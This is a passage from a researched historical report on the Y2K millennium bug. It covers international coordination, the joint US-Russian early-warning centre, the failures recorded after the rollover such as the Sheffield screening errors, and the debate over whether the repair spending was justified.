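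The ratings still had limits because each sector could design its own assessment. Even with a common benchmark, a blue rating might rest on stronger evidence in one sector than in another. In July 1999, 93 per cent of English local councils were rated amber and 6 per cent blue, but by October all were blue. The Audit Commission, which audited local government, had assessed every council and ordered extra audits of 91 that seemed at risk or had not supplied enough information. Those audits may have pushed councils to finish, but auditors also had good reason to want a reassuring result so close to the deadline. All 25 sectors were blue by the end of November.

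Britain also addressed the fear of lawsuits, using a voluntary pledge where the United States had passed two laws. In July 1998 Action 2000 launched Pledge 2000, in which organisations promised to cooperate on Y2K instead of going to court. More than 6,500 signed, and the Netherlands copied the idea. The pledge was quicker to introduce than the American laws, but it could not protect a company from being sued by a customer who had not signed. Even with the pledge in place, private firms in Britain resisted Action 2000's requests in the final months before 2000 to publish more information.

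Other countries could use the British material without building the whole system themselves. Action 2000 put its infrastructure assessment manuals online and briefed over 40 countries directly. The Ministry of Defence sent guidance to more than 70 armed forces. Some developing countries acknowledged that they could not have made as much progress without the experience of Britain and other countries that had started earlier.

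### The American and Russian centre in Colorado

The United States and Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use, and each watched for the other's missiles with satellites and radars. Officials in both countries said the date change could not launch a missile by itself. The greater worry was that a computer might falsely report an attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), leaders on either side would have had only six to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

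False alarms of nuclear attack had happened before, for reasons unrelated to Y2K. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes how someone mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a huge Soviet attack into a computer at the American command centre under Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado. American leaders discovered the error when they checked the raw satellite data, which showed no launch. In January 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Boris Yeltsin came within eight minutes of ordering a counterattack.

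The American alarm ended when people checked a second source of information. Russia was less able to make such a check because its early-warning system had decayed since the Soviet Union broke up. A researcher named Kraig warned that Russian nuclear systems were also at risk of Y2K failures (GCN, 1998). In September 1998 Yeltsin and Clinton agreed to build a permanent centre in Russia where the two countries would share warnings of missile launches.

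The United States and Russia could not build a permanent joint early warning center before 2000, so the Americans proposed a temporary one in Colorado Springs. Russia agreed in February 1999, according to *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, a report by the Defense Department's news service (Garamone, 1999). Russia put off taking part after NATO began bombing Serbia over Kosovo, according to Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999). The defense ministers, William Cohen and Igor Sergeyev, signed a joint statement in Moscow on 13 September, which left less than four months to prepare the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base. The United States paid for the center, which defense officials expected to cost about $8 million, though the Los Angeles Times later gave a figure of $4.5 million.

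Nineteen Russian officers worked with American officers over the New Year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. From 30 December they worked around the clock in shifts, each with three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) relayed information from American radars and satellites to their screens, and they had a secure telephone line to Moscow.

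The two sides had found it extremely difficult to agree on what to reveal. For each launch they settled on seven facts:

- when the missile took off;
- where it started;
- which way it was heading;
- when it would land;
- where it would land;
- what type of booster it used;
- whether there was one missile or several.

They limited the monitoring to launches of 500 kilometres or more. The crews also tested a website where each country could announce planned rocket launches so that the other would not mistake them for attacks.

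If a Russian radar had wrongly shown American missiles approaching, the Russian officers in Colorado could have checked the American data, seen no launch and telephoned Moscow. But their superiors would have had to trust information from the country that seemed to be attacking them, and decide within minutes. Having their own officers in the room would have helped, though those officers still depended on what NORAD sent to their screens.

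The Americans got less in return. *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999), another report from the Defense Department's news service, announced the agreement and said the centre would monitor early-warning data from both sides. But Russia supplied no electronic data, and its officers could only pass on information orally over the hotline. Some analysts thought Russia did not want the Americans to see how badly its warning system had decayed.

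By late December the Pentagon was playing down the danger. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told The Washington Times (1999) that officials did "not worry" about early-warning systems getting false reports. By then the United States had given Russia more than $10 million to upgrade critical computer systems, according to RFE/RL.

Nothing went wrong with the warning systems. Before midnight the crews saw three Scud missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya, but these flew too short a distance to count. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), Peter Verga, a senior Pentagon official, said on 1 January that there was "nothing to report from Colorado Springs" and that the repaired hotlines and their backups had all worked. Hamre added that American early-warning satellites had worked without interruption, although a separate reconnaissance system had failed for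 a few hours.

Because the night was quiet, the centre's staff tested the telephones and the shifts, but not whether a Russian officer in Colorado could have convinced Moscow that an alarm was false. The centre's clearest achievement was getting the two militaries to work together again soon after Kosovo. Hamre called it "an act of reassurance". The two countries continued their earlier plan for a permanent centre, and in June 2000 they signed a memorandum on sharing warnings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News* (2000) lists reports that each side would send the other data from its sensors continuously and almost immediately. That was much more than Russia had provided in Colorado, but the two governments still had to build the centre and supply the data.

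### Was a common threat enough?

The IYCC gave two main reasons why so many governments cooperated. Y2K threatened every country, so each could save time and money by learning from the others. Countries also depended on one another for supplies and services, so each had an interest in its neighbours' repairs. The fixed deadline made cooperation urgent.

The IYCC explained its own success in a report that its steering committee approved. It recruited four independent reviewers, but the work was hurried. *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that McConnell discussed whether academics might help with an evaluation and that participants wanted a report out by early February if possible.

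Bosch (2017), one of the four reviewers, also found in *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation* that cooperation had reached unusual levels, even during the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir. But she stressed that governments, companies and international organisations had quite different motives. A donor might support the same repairs to protect its trade, a developing country to get money for new equipment, and a multinational to keep a factory open.

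A common threat also does not explain when governments coordinated. Countries were already exposed to Y2K, and to each other's failures, when the World Bank began its outreach in 1997. Yet at the end of 1998 many delegates still did not know why they had come to New York. They first had to learn that the threat was real, and the seminars, grants and UN meetings helped them do so.

What governments had to give up also mattered. A government could tell another country which telephone switch had failed a test while giving up very little and revealing no military secret. Russia and the United States faced a far worse danger from a false missile warning, and each depended completely on the other's restraint. By the IYCC's reasoning, they should have cooperated more than anyone, but the war over Kosovo delayed their agreement for months, and Russia never connected its sensors to the centre.

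## What failed when the date arrived, and who was watching?

In the United States, the Information Coordination Center (ICC) monitored the rollover for the federal government. On 28 December 1999 it began taking reports from federal agencies, states, industries and other countries. About 175 to 200 people worked there, including a small administrative staff, officials on loan from the agencies, and contractors who supported the data systems.

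### How a report reached the ICC

If a power station had gone down at midnight, its owner would have told NERC, the electricity industry's council. NERC had people in the Department of Energy's emergency operations centre, alongside staff from the oil and gas associations. Both NERC and the department sent reports to the ICC, where an energy team would have checked the report of the outage and summarised it for Koskinen. GAO listed NERC as one of 11 National Information Centers. Most of the centers were trade associations, and together they covered sectors such as airlines, finance, medicines, shops and telephones.

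States reported through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose ten regional centres contacted any state that had not reported. About 750 local governments also filed their own reports. For other countries, the ICC relied mainly on the IYCC's website and on American embassies. Koskinen described the embassy reports as a users' view of whether services such as power and telephones were working.

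Each organisation had to report twice a day until 7 January, and again whenever its condition changed significantly. It rated itself green if it was working normally, yellow if its service was reduced, and red if its service was significantly reduced. The ICC assumed every organisation was green until somebody reported a serious enough problem. A company that fixed a fault within an hour, or worked around it by hand, could stay green.

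ICC staff also read the news and followed up on stories that looked important. When a website described a fault in a hospital's dispensing system, a health official at the ICC asked the FDA about it. The FDA investigated and found the story was false.

By design, the ICC gathered information and left decisions to the agencies, which kept their own powers to act. Many senior agency officials worked in the centre over the New Year, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought this would have saved time in a national crisis. The committee also noted that the ICC had started late and that its reporting system had problems during a December 1999 exercise, though it gave no details.

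The committee, which had its own desk at the ICC, and GAO both concluded that the reporting worked during the rollover, but they were judging it on a quiet weekend. According to *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000), the newsletter of the National Communications System, the federal body for emergency telecommunications, the body's watch centre was ready to take reports from 82 telephone companies, which could report anonymously. It received 20 status reports on the first day and nearly 260 around New Year's Eve, but only three of the problems needed a trouble ticket shared with the industry. Two of those were overseas, and regional companies dealt with them. The centre was sending staff home by midnight on the West Coast. On 3 January its reporting database went down for five minutes because of a conflict with a tape backup.

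### Failures in the first days

The rollover fell on a Friday night, which gave most organisations two days to test their systems before business resumed. GAO considered this a key reason the errors did so little harm. At Oak Ridge, a Department of Energy nuclear site, staff tested a system that tracked nuclear material and did not normally run at weekends. A file transfer failed because one part of the software had begun naming files with a four-digit year, while the part that transferred them was written for two digits. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape and soon corrected the fault.

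The most serious military failure began shortly after midnight Greenwich time, which was early evening on 31 December in Washington. A ground station could no longer process data from intelligence satellites, although the satellites were working. The Department of Defense switched to backup procedures that covered its most urgent needs but left it operating below its normal peacetime level. The station returned to full operation on 3 January. But according to Thomas, the department lost all of this data for two and a half hours and then received only a little data from five satellites for several days. Hamre later said that the backup had restored operations within hours, which fits both accounts if he meant partial operations.

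The date change at midnight Greenwich time also shut down a system at eight sites, including Atlanta, Denver and LaGuardia in New York, that warns airports of sudden wind changes near the ground. These changes can endanger aircraft taking off or landing. Technicians restarted the computers, which took five minutes at one site and 2 hours 12 minutes at the slowest. The FAA had no backup for this system. GAO noted that the failure could have affected flights in severe weather, so good weather was part of the reason it did no harm.

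Medicare had two separate problems. On 3 January its managers learned that a bank could not receive electronic payment instructions from six of the contractors that processed claims. The contractors sent the instructions on diskettes by overnight mail until the bank fixed its software on 6 January. At least $50 million in payments to hospitals and other providers arrived a day late.

The other problem, misdated Medicare claims, lasted longer. GAO reported that by mid-February, 45 Medicare contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 submitters. Most came from doctors, hospitals and other providers that had not updated their own systems. One contractor corrected the dates on about 11,000 claims, but Medicare officials told it to stop because they were concerned about changing claims without the providers' agreement. After that, the data centres returned such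 claims. The government still depended on hundreds of outside offices to submit correct dates, even though Medicare's repaired computers could recognise wrong ones.

Many small shops and mail-order firms had also left their software unrepaired. More than 7,000 of them used a card-payment program whose maker had told users in February 1999 that they would need an upgrade. Without it, the program charged some shoppers more than once for the same purchase, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions. The card companies stopped settling payments for these merchants until they upgraded, and more than 5,800 had done so by 19 January.

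GAO also recorded how long several smaller failures lasted:

| Failure | How long it lasted | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago could not pass on about $700,000 in tax payments from 68 banks | Overnight | Processed the payments the next day with the original date |
| Telephone systems in Florida and Kentucky rejected some unemployment claims | Until 4 January in Florida and 7 January in Kentucky | Asked fewer than 150 claimants to post paper forms |
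| Seven of eight dispatch servers failed at the Navajo Nation's police | Staff had repaired all of them by 19 January | Dispatched officers by hand |
| Guam's computers for food aid and other benefits were not ready | Until replacement systems were in place | Processed cases by hand |
| Communications between two banks in Sudan failed | Two days | Fixed the communications software |

Kazakhstan had a harder time with manual work. One of its power stations could not afford to replace its faulty systems, so staff had controlled part of the process by hand since 1 January. Kazakhstan told the IYCC on 6 January that this caused "certain difficulties" because each power unit had 250 devices to control. It did not report any loss of output, and the station counted as working normally as long as its staff could keep up.

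### The Sheffield screening errors

The best-documented harm to patients came to light months later in England. The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used a program to estimate a pregnant woman's chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. On 1 January 2000 the program began to miscalculate the mother's age. Staff did not correct the error until 23 May, according to *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service* (Chozos, 2009), a doctoral thesis that used the official inquiry's timeline.

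The program started with the risk for a woman of the mother's age and adjusted it using her blood test results. Hospitals usually offered a further test if the final risk was above a cut-off between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. A woman whose age gave a risk of 1 in 150, and whose blood results left it unchanged, should have been offered the test. If the program mistakenly started from a younger woman's risk of 1 in 1,000, it would have put her in the low-risk group, and nothing in her report would have looked wrong.

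This happened to 158 women, by Chozos's count. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, a news story about the inquiry report, puts the figure at 150, among about 4,000 women tested at nine hospitals. Chozos's figure works out to an average of less than one missed high-risk result per hospital per week. Midwives could notice the error only by realising that high-risk results had become unusually rare.

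In mid-January, a senior nurse at another hospital telephoned the laboratory to say that too few high-risk results were coming back. She soon called again about an older woman whom the program had rated low-risk, even though women over 35 normally counted as high-risk. A member of the laboratory staff asked the colleague who had tested the program for Y2K and was told that the tests had gone well. The laboratory did not record the complaint in its book of abnormal results.

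A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern in late April and May. She called laboratory staff twice without result, once reaching the person who had dealt with the January complaints. The laboratory's computer technician had also asked for an audit in April, but nobody had carried it out.

Staff finally became suspicious because of an unrelated mistake. On 17 May, the hospital's antenatal clinic asked the laboratory to correct two women's dates of birth, one of which was wrong by about two years. When the laboratory entered the right dates, the calculated risks did not change. Absences and missed messages delayed the investigation for several more days. Once staff examined the program, they found and fixed the fault within 37 minutes.

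By then some women were far into their pregnancies, and the delay had left them less time for further tests and a decision. Chozos reports that two of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent also reports two abortions, but four births. Both drew on the same inquiry, and the difference remains unexplained.

Thomas says the problem was discovered when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The inquiry's timeline is more convincing because it records dated calls about missing high-risk results, beginning in January.

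The successful Y2K tests had made the error harder to find because staff treated them as proof that the program was sound. The aluminium plant had been able to warn its sister plant in Tasmania, but no other laboratory could warn Sheffield. The hospital said that no other British hospital used the program for this purpose, according to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*.

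### Unrepaired code and faulty repairs

It is often hard to tell whether a system failed because nobody repaired it or because a repair went wrong. The Medicare providers and the card merchants are the clearest cases of neglect, since others using the same services had upgraded and avoided the trouble. Kazakhstan and Guam also knew before the rollover that their systems were not ready. At Sheffield, by contrast, staff had checked the program and missed the fault.

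Some repairs caused failures of their own. The Senate committee listed these among its examples:

- In Manatee County, Florida, changes intended as Y2K repairs put wrong information on water, sewer and refuse bills. About 20,000 customers received correct bills a month late.
- In Milwaukee, a telephone company updated the software that produced its directory. The new version introduced so many errors into the government listings that the company agreed to reprint them.
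- In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down on 29 December during Y2K testing.

Thomas also blames a faulty repair for the loss of the Pentagon's satellite data. If he is right, work meant to prevent failures caused the most serious American military failure of the rollover. But he includes this in a list compiled from other reports, and GAO traces the fault only to the ground station. GAO also does not say whether the wind-shear system had been repaired, or whether a repair had caused the mismatch at Oak Ridge.

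Hurried system replacements could cause trouble long after the rollover. Thomas describes an Australian utility that replaced its systems and could no longer issue accurate bills, collect direct debits or monitor its finances. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. He says companies rarely described such failures as Y2K problems, so any count of January's faults probably understates the damage the repairs caused.

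### Why nobody has a full count

On 18 January, Koskinen said he had seen a list of about 90 faults around the world. By the end of February the Senate committee knew of hundreds, and it expected the full number would never be known. Companies had no reason to announce a problem they could quietly fix, and the government could not make them report it. Koskinen had said on 3 January that some firms were probably having computer trouble without telling the ICC.

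The ICC was also looking for interruptions to services, so organisations did not have to report many smaller faults. Its director encouraged people to record minor incidents in the form's space for remarks, but some organisations wrote a great deal there and others left it blank. An industry with many remarks might therefore have had more faults than others, or only staff who reported more conscientiously.

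Governments reported failures just as unevenly. The 32 countries that declared no incidents on the IYCC's website included Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway. Yet the committee's own list includes failures of bus ticket machines in Australia, prison doors in Canada, cash registers in Germany and hospital X-ray machines in Norway. It also includes British birth certificates dated 1900 and surveys in which about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain reported computer failures. If those surveys were even roughly right, thousands of British firms had failures.

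The committee used sources it considered reliable, but it could not verify the examples it took from them or be sure that Y2K had caused each one. Its list includes a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, for which it gives no cause, and an emergency telephone failure in Minneapolis, which it attributes to a system upgrade. Other lists can be harder to trust. Thomas repeats a report of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee lists a large drop in output at a Ukrainian nuclear plant and mostly minor faults at plants in the other three countries, but no shutdowns.

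Official monitoring also ended too early to catch slow or hidden errors. The ICC stopped full operations on 7 January, took daily emails from agencies until the end of the month, and planned to reopen only for leap day. Gartner Group had expected Y2K problems to peak in the middle of 2000. Sheffield's laboratory found its error nearly three months after the Senate committee published its final report and closed. The official record is therefore good evidence about whether power, telephones and banks kept working in early January, but much weaker evidence about how often computers gave wrong answers.

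### What the rollover tested

The rollover tested whether the government could get a very large number of people to their posts and keep them in touch. FEMA had about 800 employees on duty. For the first time, a single threat had emergency managers in all 50 states and the territories working at once and in direct contact with FEMA. The National Communications System had also brought together 312 radio stations in case the telephones failed, and these sent in 1,155 reports that they were available. It had issued more than 7,650 cards that gave emergency officials priority on crowded telephone lines.

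These preparations showed that the links worked, but nobody had to use them to manage a large emergency. The telecommunications watch centre had trained its staff to prioritise problems if many networks failed at once, including networks abroad, but there were only three trouble tickets, so they never had to. FEMA never had to ration generators or repair crews among states, and no state had to go without help because its neighbours were also in trouble.

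The ICC also did not have to show that it could turn many simultaneous reports into a useful picture. During a large power failure, some of the people reporting to it might have lost their own computers or telephones. A sector that could not send a report might have been in more trouble than one that rated itself red, and staff would have had to work out which missing reports were signs of trouble. FEMA's regional centres practised part of this by calling states that had not reported, but the telephones were working at the time.

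The manual workarounds got a more realistic test, because people used them to pay hospitals, dispatch police and run part of a power station. Most of these cases were small or brief. Contractors could send diskettes to one bank for three days, and Florida and Kentucky could ask fewer than 150 people to mail their claims. The power station operators, in Kazakhstan, found manual control difficult in less than a week.

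## Was a disaster averted, or was the danger overstated?

January 2000 may have been calm because engineers repaired the dangerous faults in time, or because few of the faults were dangerous. Both explanations are partly true, so the dispute is about how much of the work was necessary. Critics say most organisations could have fixed on failure, repairing a system only after it went wrong. Defenders say this would have left too many organisations with broken systems at the same time.

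### Quiggin's case for fixing on failure

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, was one of the few people who doubted the danger in print before 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. He accepted that organisations should repair in advance the few critical systems that had to run without a break, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, but he wanted them to fix nearly everything else only after it failed.

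He started from the fact that computers were always going wrong. Offices had learned to work around errors, and where a failure would be dangerous, engineers installed an independent backup or designed the equipment to stop safely. Railway crossing gates, for example, drop shut when they lose power. He reasoned that programs must also have been getting leap years wrong since the 1960s, with consequences too small for anyone to report.

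Italy was his main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated, months before the rollover, that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of Y2K work thought even those repairs inadequate. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British body that campaigned on Y2K, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Italy then came through the rollover about as well as Australia, where officials estimated Y2K spending at A$12 billion.

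Schools and small firms that had done little to prepare also reopened in January with few problems. The President's Council had reported surveys in which more than 70 per cent of companies said they had experienced Y2K errors before the rollover, almost all without the public noticing. The Council concluded that firms could fix most such errors without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin replied that most small businesses had therefore succeeded by waiting for systems to fail and then fixing them, and that large organisations could have done the same with most of their systems.

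Quiggin also thought that events in 1999 had already undermined the forecasts. Programs that worked with future dates were handling dates in 2000, and many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year. In the working paper behind his article, *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004), he cites a Gartner Group forecast that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent during 2000. That implied nearly twice as many failures after 1999 as during it. Quiggin knew of no reported failure of a critical system in 1999, so scaling up from that year gave him a best estimate of zero critical failures in 2000, even if everyone stopped making repairs.

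This calculation assumes that the failures of 1999 were a fair sample of those still to come, which they probably were not. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a study for the Department of Commerce, pointed out that errors before the date change often affected forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can usually do without for a while. Programmers had also repaired many systems by then, so a quiet 1999 could not show what would have happened without repairs. It does support the narrower conclusion that the work still unfinished in 1999 was less urgent than many people feared.

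By the middle of 1999, when Quiggin considered the evidence decisive, most of the money had already been spent. Brown and Campbell estimated that Americans had spent about $30 billion a year on Y2K since 1997 and would spend about $100 billion altogether. Stopping all the work at the beginning of 1999 would have saved roughly $30 billion, and stopping in the middle of the year would have saved about $15 billion.

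### Why institutions might have overspent

Quiggin attributed the spending to incentives inside organisations, not simply to computer suppliers lobbying governments. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for the savings and most of the blame if something broke. Arguing for checking everything carried almost no risk, because if nothing failed in January, people could always credit the checks.

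Lawsuits made this worse. Jurors could easily understand a date fault, and they tended to be hard on firms that had knowingly ignored a risk. Quiggin thought that a firm whose systems failed after it skipped repairs would almost certainly lose in court, while nobody would sue a firm for being too careful. He thought this explained why the English-speaking countries, which rely more on such lawsuits, had worried most. Everyone would have gained from more scepticism, but each sceptic bore the risk of being wrong. Predictions of the end of civilisation also made it easier for officials to present a complete repair programme as the moderate choice.

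Koskinen unintentionally supported part of this account. In an interview in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he argued that the spending was sensible because a company whose systems failed in January could not have defended itself by saying "Look how much money I saved". This is the fear of blame that Quiggin thought had distorted the spending.

There is good evidence of some waste. Thomas, who sold Y2K services and thought the threat was real, says that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would buy replacements. In *Y2K*, a post on his blog 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin recalled sitting on the board of a government organisation that mainly produced reports. None of its systems depended critically on the date, but the recommended checks included its microwave ovens.

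But we cannot infer from fear of blame how much organisations overspent, and they were also under pressure to spend less. Brown and Campbell compared Y2K repairs to insurance. A firm in a competitive market could not pass the cost on to its customers unless its rivals had spent as much, so it had a reason to buy only the protection it needed. In 1998, Koskinen worried about businesses that knew of the problem and planned to do nothing. Overspending was most likely where managers faced little competition and close scrutiny, as in government agencies and regulated monopolies.

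### The case that the repairs were necessary

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in February 2000 that the effort had been justified. Testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the consequences of inaction were "too dire to justify a lesser effort". The International Y2K Cooperation Center thought that unrepaired faults would have seriously disrupted finance, business, health and government. It was less certain about electricity and telecommunications, which it thought the faults could have interrupted.

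Koskinen went further, telling the Office of International Information Programs that if nobody had done any more work after early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end". He expected the New York Stock Exchange would not have opened on 3 January, banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed, payroll systems would have stopped, and telephone services and some power systems would have deteriorated over time. He also cited Los Angeles County, which had examined thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 per cent would have stopped without repairs.

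Koskinen testified that he knew nobody working on Y2K who doubted they had avoided "a major risk of systemic failure", as quoted in the Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*. This is weak evidence, because people who had spent years on the repairs were unlikely to call them unnecessary. The Los Angeles estimate is more useful because it came from looking at actual systems, though Koskinen did not explain how the county had tested them.

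Thomas lists faults that engineers caught before any harm was done. The Ministry of Defence discovered that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The United States Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering and fire detection. BP Exploration told its consultants that one error found on its oil platforms had justified its whole Y2K programme. When engineers moved the clock at London's Millennium Dome past midnight, error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them.

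These cases show that some unrepaired systems would have failed and a few of the failures would have been dangerous. Thomas collected striking examples rather than a representative sample, so they do not establish how common such systems were. Most of the cases also fall under Quiggin's exception for critical systems.

Thomas accepted that suppliers had exaggerated the threat to sell equipment, journalists to get headlines, and some experts to make managers pay attention. He also thought that systems had turned out to depend on one another less closely than feared, so one failure was less likely to cause many others. He and Quiggin therefore agree that critical systems needed repair and that the worst predictions were wrong. They disagree mainly about ordinary business software, where much of the money was spent.

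### What the work cost

Nobody knows how much money the world spent, because organisations counted it in different ways and many did not publish a figure. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem and Koskinen give these estimates:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | Federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Department of Commerce | American government and business | About $100 billion |
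| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150 billion to $225 billion |
| Koskinen | World | About $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A journalist for *Newsweek* | World | $500 billion |

Koskinen assumed that the United States had accounted for nearly half of all spending, so he doubled the Department of Commerce's estimate to get his world figure. Quiggin used $500 billion as an upper figure for the world. A different figure would change the amount that organisations could have wasted, but not his argument.

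Much of the money also bought equipment that organisations would have needed anyway. Koskinen said that many companies replaced old systems two or three years early because it made little sense to repair systems they would soon replace. Suppose a company spent $10 million in 1998 on a system it would otherwise have bought in 2000. At 5 per cent annual interest, buying early cost the company about $1 million, although its accounts might show $10 million of Y2K spending.

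Umpleby, in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reported from a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000 that repairs had usually cost less than 1 per cent of operating revenue, and that preparing computers for the euro cost three to six times as much. The low cost of Y2K repairs made it reasonable for a firm to repair a system it could not operate without, even if the chance of failure was small, but it does not justify checking systems whose failure would hardly have mattered.

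### Why late starters escaped

Quiggin's comparison depends on how much repair work the late starters did and how much they had at risk. Defenders of the repairs gave several reasons why a country could start late and still have few problems in January 2000.

**Lower dependence on computers.** Koskinen said that power and telephone systems in most developing countries used analogue controls with gauges, which did not process dates. Quiggin accepted that this might explain the results in very poor countries but called it an absurd explanation for Italy. He added that less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied on older computers. That objection applies to countries with old mainframes, but not to those that had never computerised their power or telephone systems.

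The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) compared countries' Y2K spending by dividing each country's total by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for its number of automated systems. Across 50 countries, the resulting index ranged from $318 per line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. An appendix quoted by Thomas puts the United States at about $195, Italy at $97 and Venezuela at $38. The IYCC concluded that countries that depended more on computers had spent proportionately more to fix them.

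The index measures how much countries spent, so a country could score highly because its managers were nervous, whether or not it needed the repairs. But the index weakens two of Quiggin's claims. Italy spent an estimated $2.5 billion, about half as much per telephone line as the United States, so it cannot be counted among the countries that did almost nothing. Sweden scored highest and is not an English-speaking country, so lawsuits and English-language newspapers cannot explain all the heavy spending.

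Another flaw in the comparison with Italy is that the figures appear to cover only 1999, since the American total of $34 billion is close to the Department of Commerce's estimate for a single year. Dividing the department's $100 billion estimate for the whole effort by the same 172 million American lines gives about $580 per line. Italy started later and probably spent less before 1999, so the gap between the two countries over the whole effort was probably wider than two to one.

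**Repairs by multinational companies.** Italy's Y2K coordinator had no office, staff or budget for several months after his appointment. When he asked the main utilities about their repairs, they told him, "It's been fixed." According to Umpleby, multinational companies had apparently been working with the utilities without anyone telling the government. Shell, for example, ran training seminars and shared information about vulnerable systems. American embassies heard similar accounts from companies in other countries, and by November 1999 the American government expected few serious disruptions abroad.

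Umpleby's account is good evidence that governments underestimated the repairs in their own countries, but it relays what managers said at a conference and gives no count of the systems they fixed. It also does more to explain why utilities kept working than why schools and small shops had little trouble. If the account is right, Italy roughly followed the policy Quiggin recommended, which was to repair critical systems in advance and fix others when they failed. Italy's success would support that policy, but not the idea that critical systems needed no repair.

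Many suppliers gave customers free software patches to correct the fault. Only six to eight companies made the control systems that monitored power networks, pipelines and water supplies, so work by a few manufacturers could help operators in many countries. Late starters also learned from others' tests what they could ignore. Koskinen said that after about a year of testing, engineers stopped worrying about lifts. In mid-1999 the chemical industry's association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure that listed the few vulnerable systems in a chemical plant and explained how to fix them.

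Quiggin rightly objected that relying on others' test results contradicted the earlier advice to check vast numbers of devices one by one. Experts had warned that two devices with the same model number might contain different chips. If such differences had often mattered, borrowed results would have been unsafe to use. Late starters could rely on them because dangerous faults turned out to be rare.

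He also asked why Australia had not waited and copied others, as Italy had. For some equipment, it probably should have, but if every country had waited, there would have been no test results to copy. Large banks could not wait in any case, because their own programs took years to repair and nobody else's tests could show where the dates were in them.

In 1996, repairing business software on a mainframe cost an estimated $1 to $2 a line, and people expected a shortage of programmers to push this above $4 by 1998. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the cost instead fell to a few pennies a line because automatic tools became very good at finding and correcting dates. Repairing a program of 500,000 lines would have cost $500,000 to $1 million at the 1996 price, but only $15,000 at three cents a line.

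The lower price helped late starters catch up, but the whole job was still expensive. Koskinen noted that the federal estimate rose from under $3 billion to $8.5 billion as agencies discovered how much work they had. Programmers still had to find every system and test it after changing it. Even then, according to Brown and Campbell, some experts found that 5 to 10 per cent of the repaired software still had defects.

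The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that many countries and organisations had set their computers' clocks back, and that most repairs abroad were of this kind. It gave no count or source. If it was right, some countries that seemed to have done nothing had protected their systems at very little cost. That would support the defenders' view that systems needed attention before the date, and also Quiggin's view that much less could have been spent. But setting the clocks back was a temporary repair, and the organisations still had to make a permanent one.

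Some coal, oil and gas power stations in Russia and Ukraine had faults in their automatic controls, so their staff ran them by hand. The timing also helped electricity companies. Umpleby heard one report that demand on New Year's Eve was only a third of normal because so much equipment was switched off, and when some power equipment failed, other plants had electricity to spare. Those failures might have caused blackouts on a working day in a cold week. The evidence covers particular power stations, though, and staff could not have done the work of a large bank's computers by hand.

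### Why country comparisons cannot settle the dispute

A fair comparison would need countries that had the same number of vulnerable systems but repaired different shares of them, but the countries with the most to lose generally repaired the most. Suppose one country has 10,000 vulnerable systems and repairs 99 per cent of them, while another has 500 and repairs 80 per cent. Each is left with 100 failures. The first country prevented 9,900 failures and the second prevented only 400, but someone who compared only the remaining failures would conclude that the first country gained nothing from its extra work.

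The countries also affected one another. An Italian engineer learned from American tests which controllers to replace, and a multinational's repairs in Milan were part of a programme run from another country. Italy started late, but other countries had started early, so its result cannot show what would have happened if none had.

The outcomes were also too similar and too poorly recorded to compare in detail. Serious disruption occurred almost nowhere, and many organisations did not report smaller errors. A country with 2,000 unreported billing errors and one with 20,000 could both appear in the official record as having had no problems.

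Comparing users of the same software avoids much of this difficulty. Among American shops, for example, only those that had not upgraded their card-payment program made duplicate charges, which shows that the upgrade mattered. But most of these shops installed it within weeks, so this case also supports Quiggin's point that many organisations could recover quickly.

### How wrong was the embedded-chip forecast?

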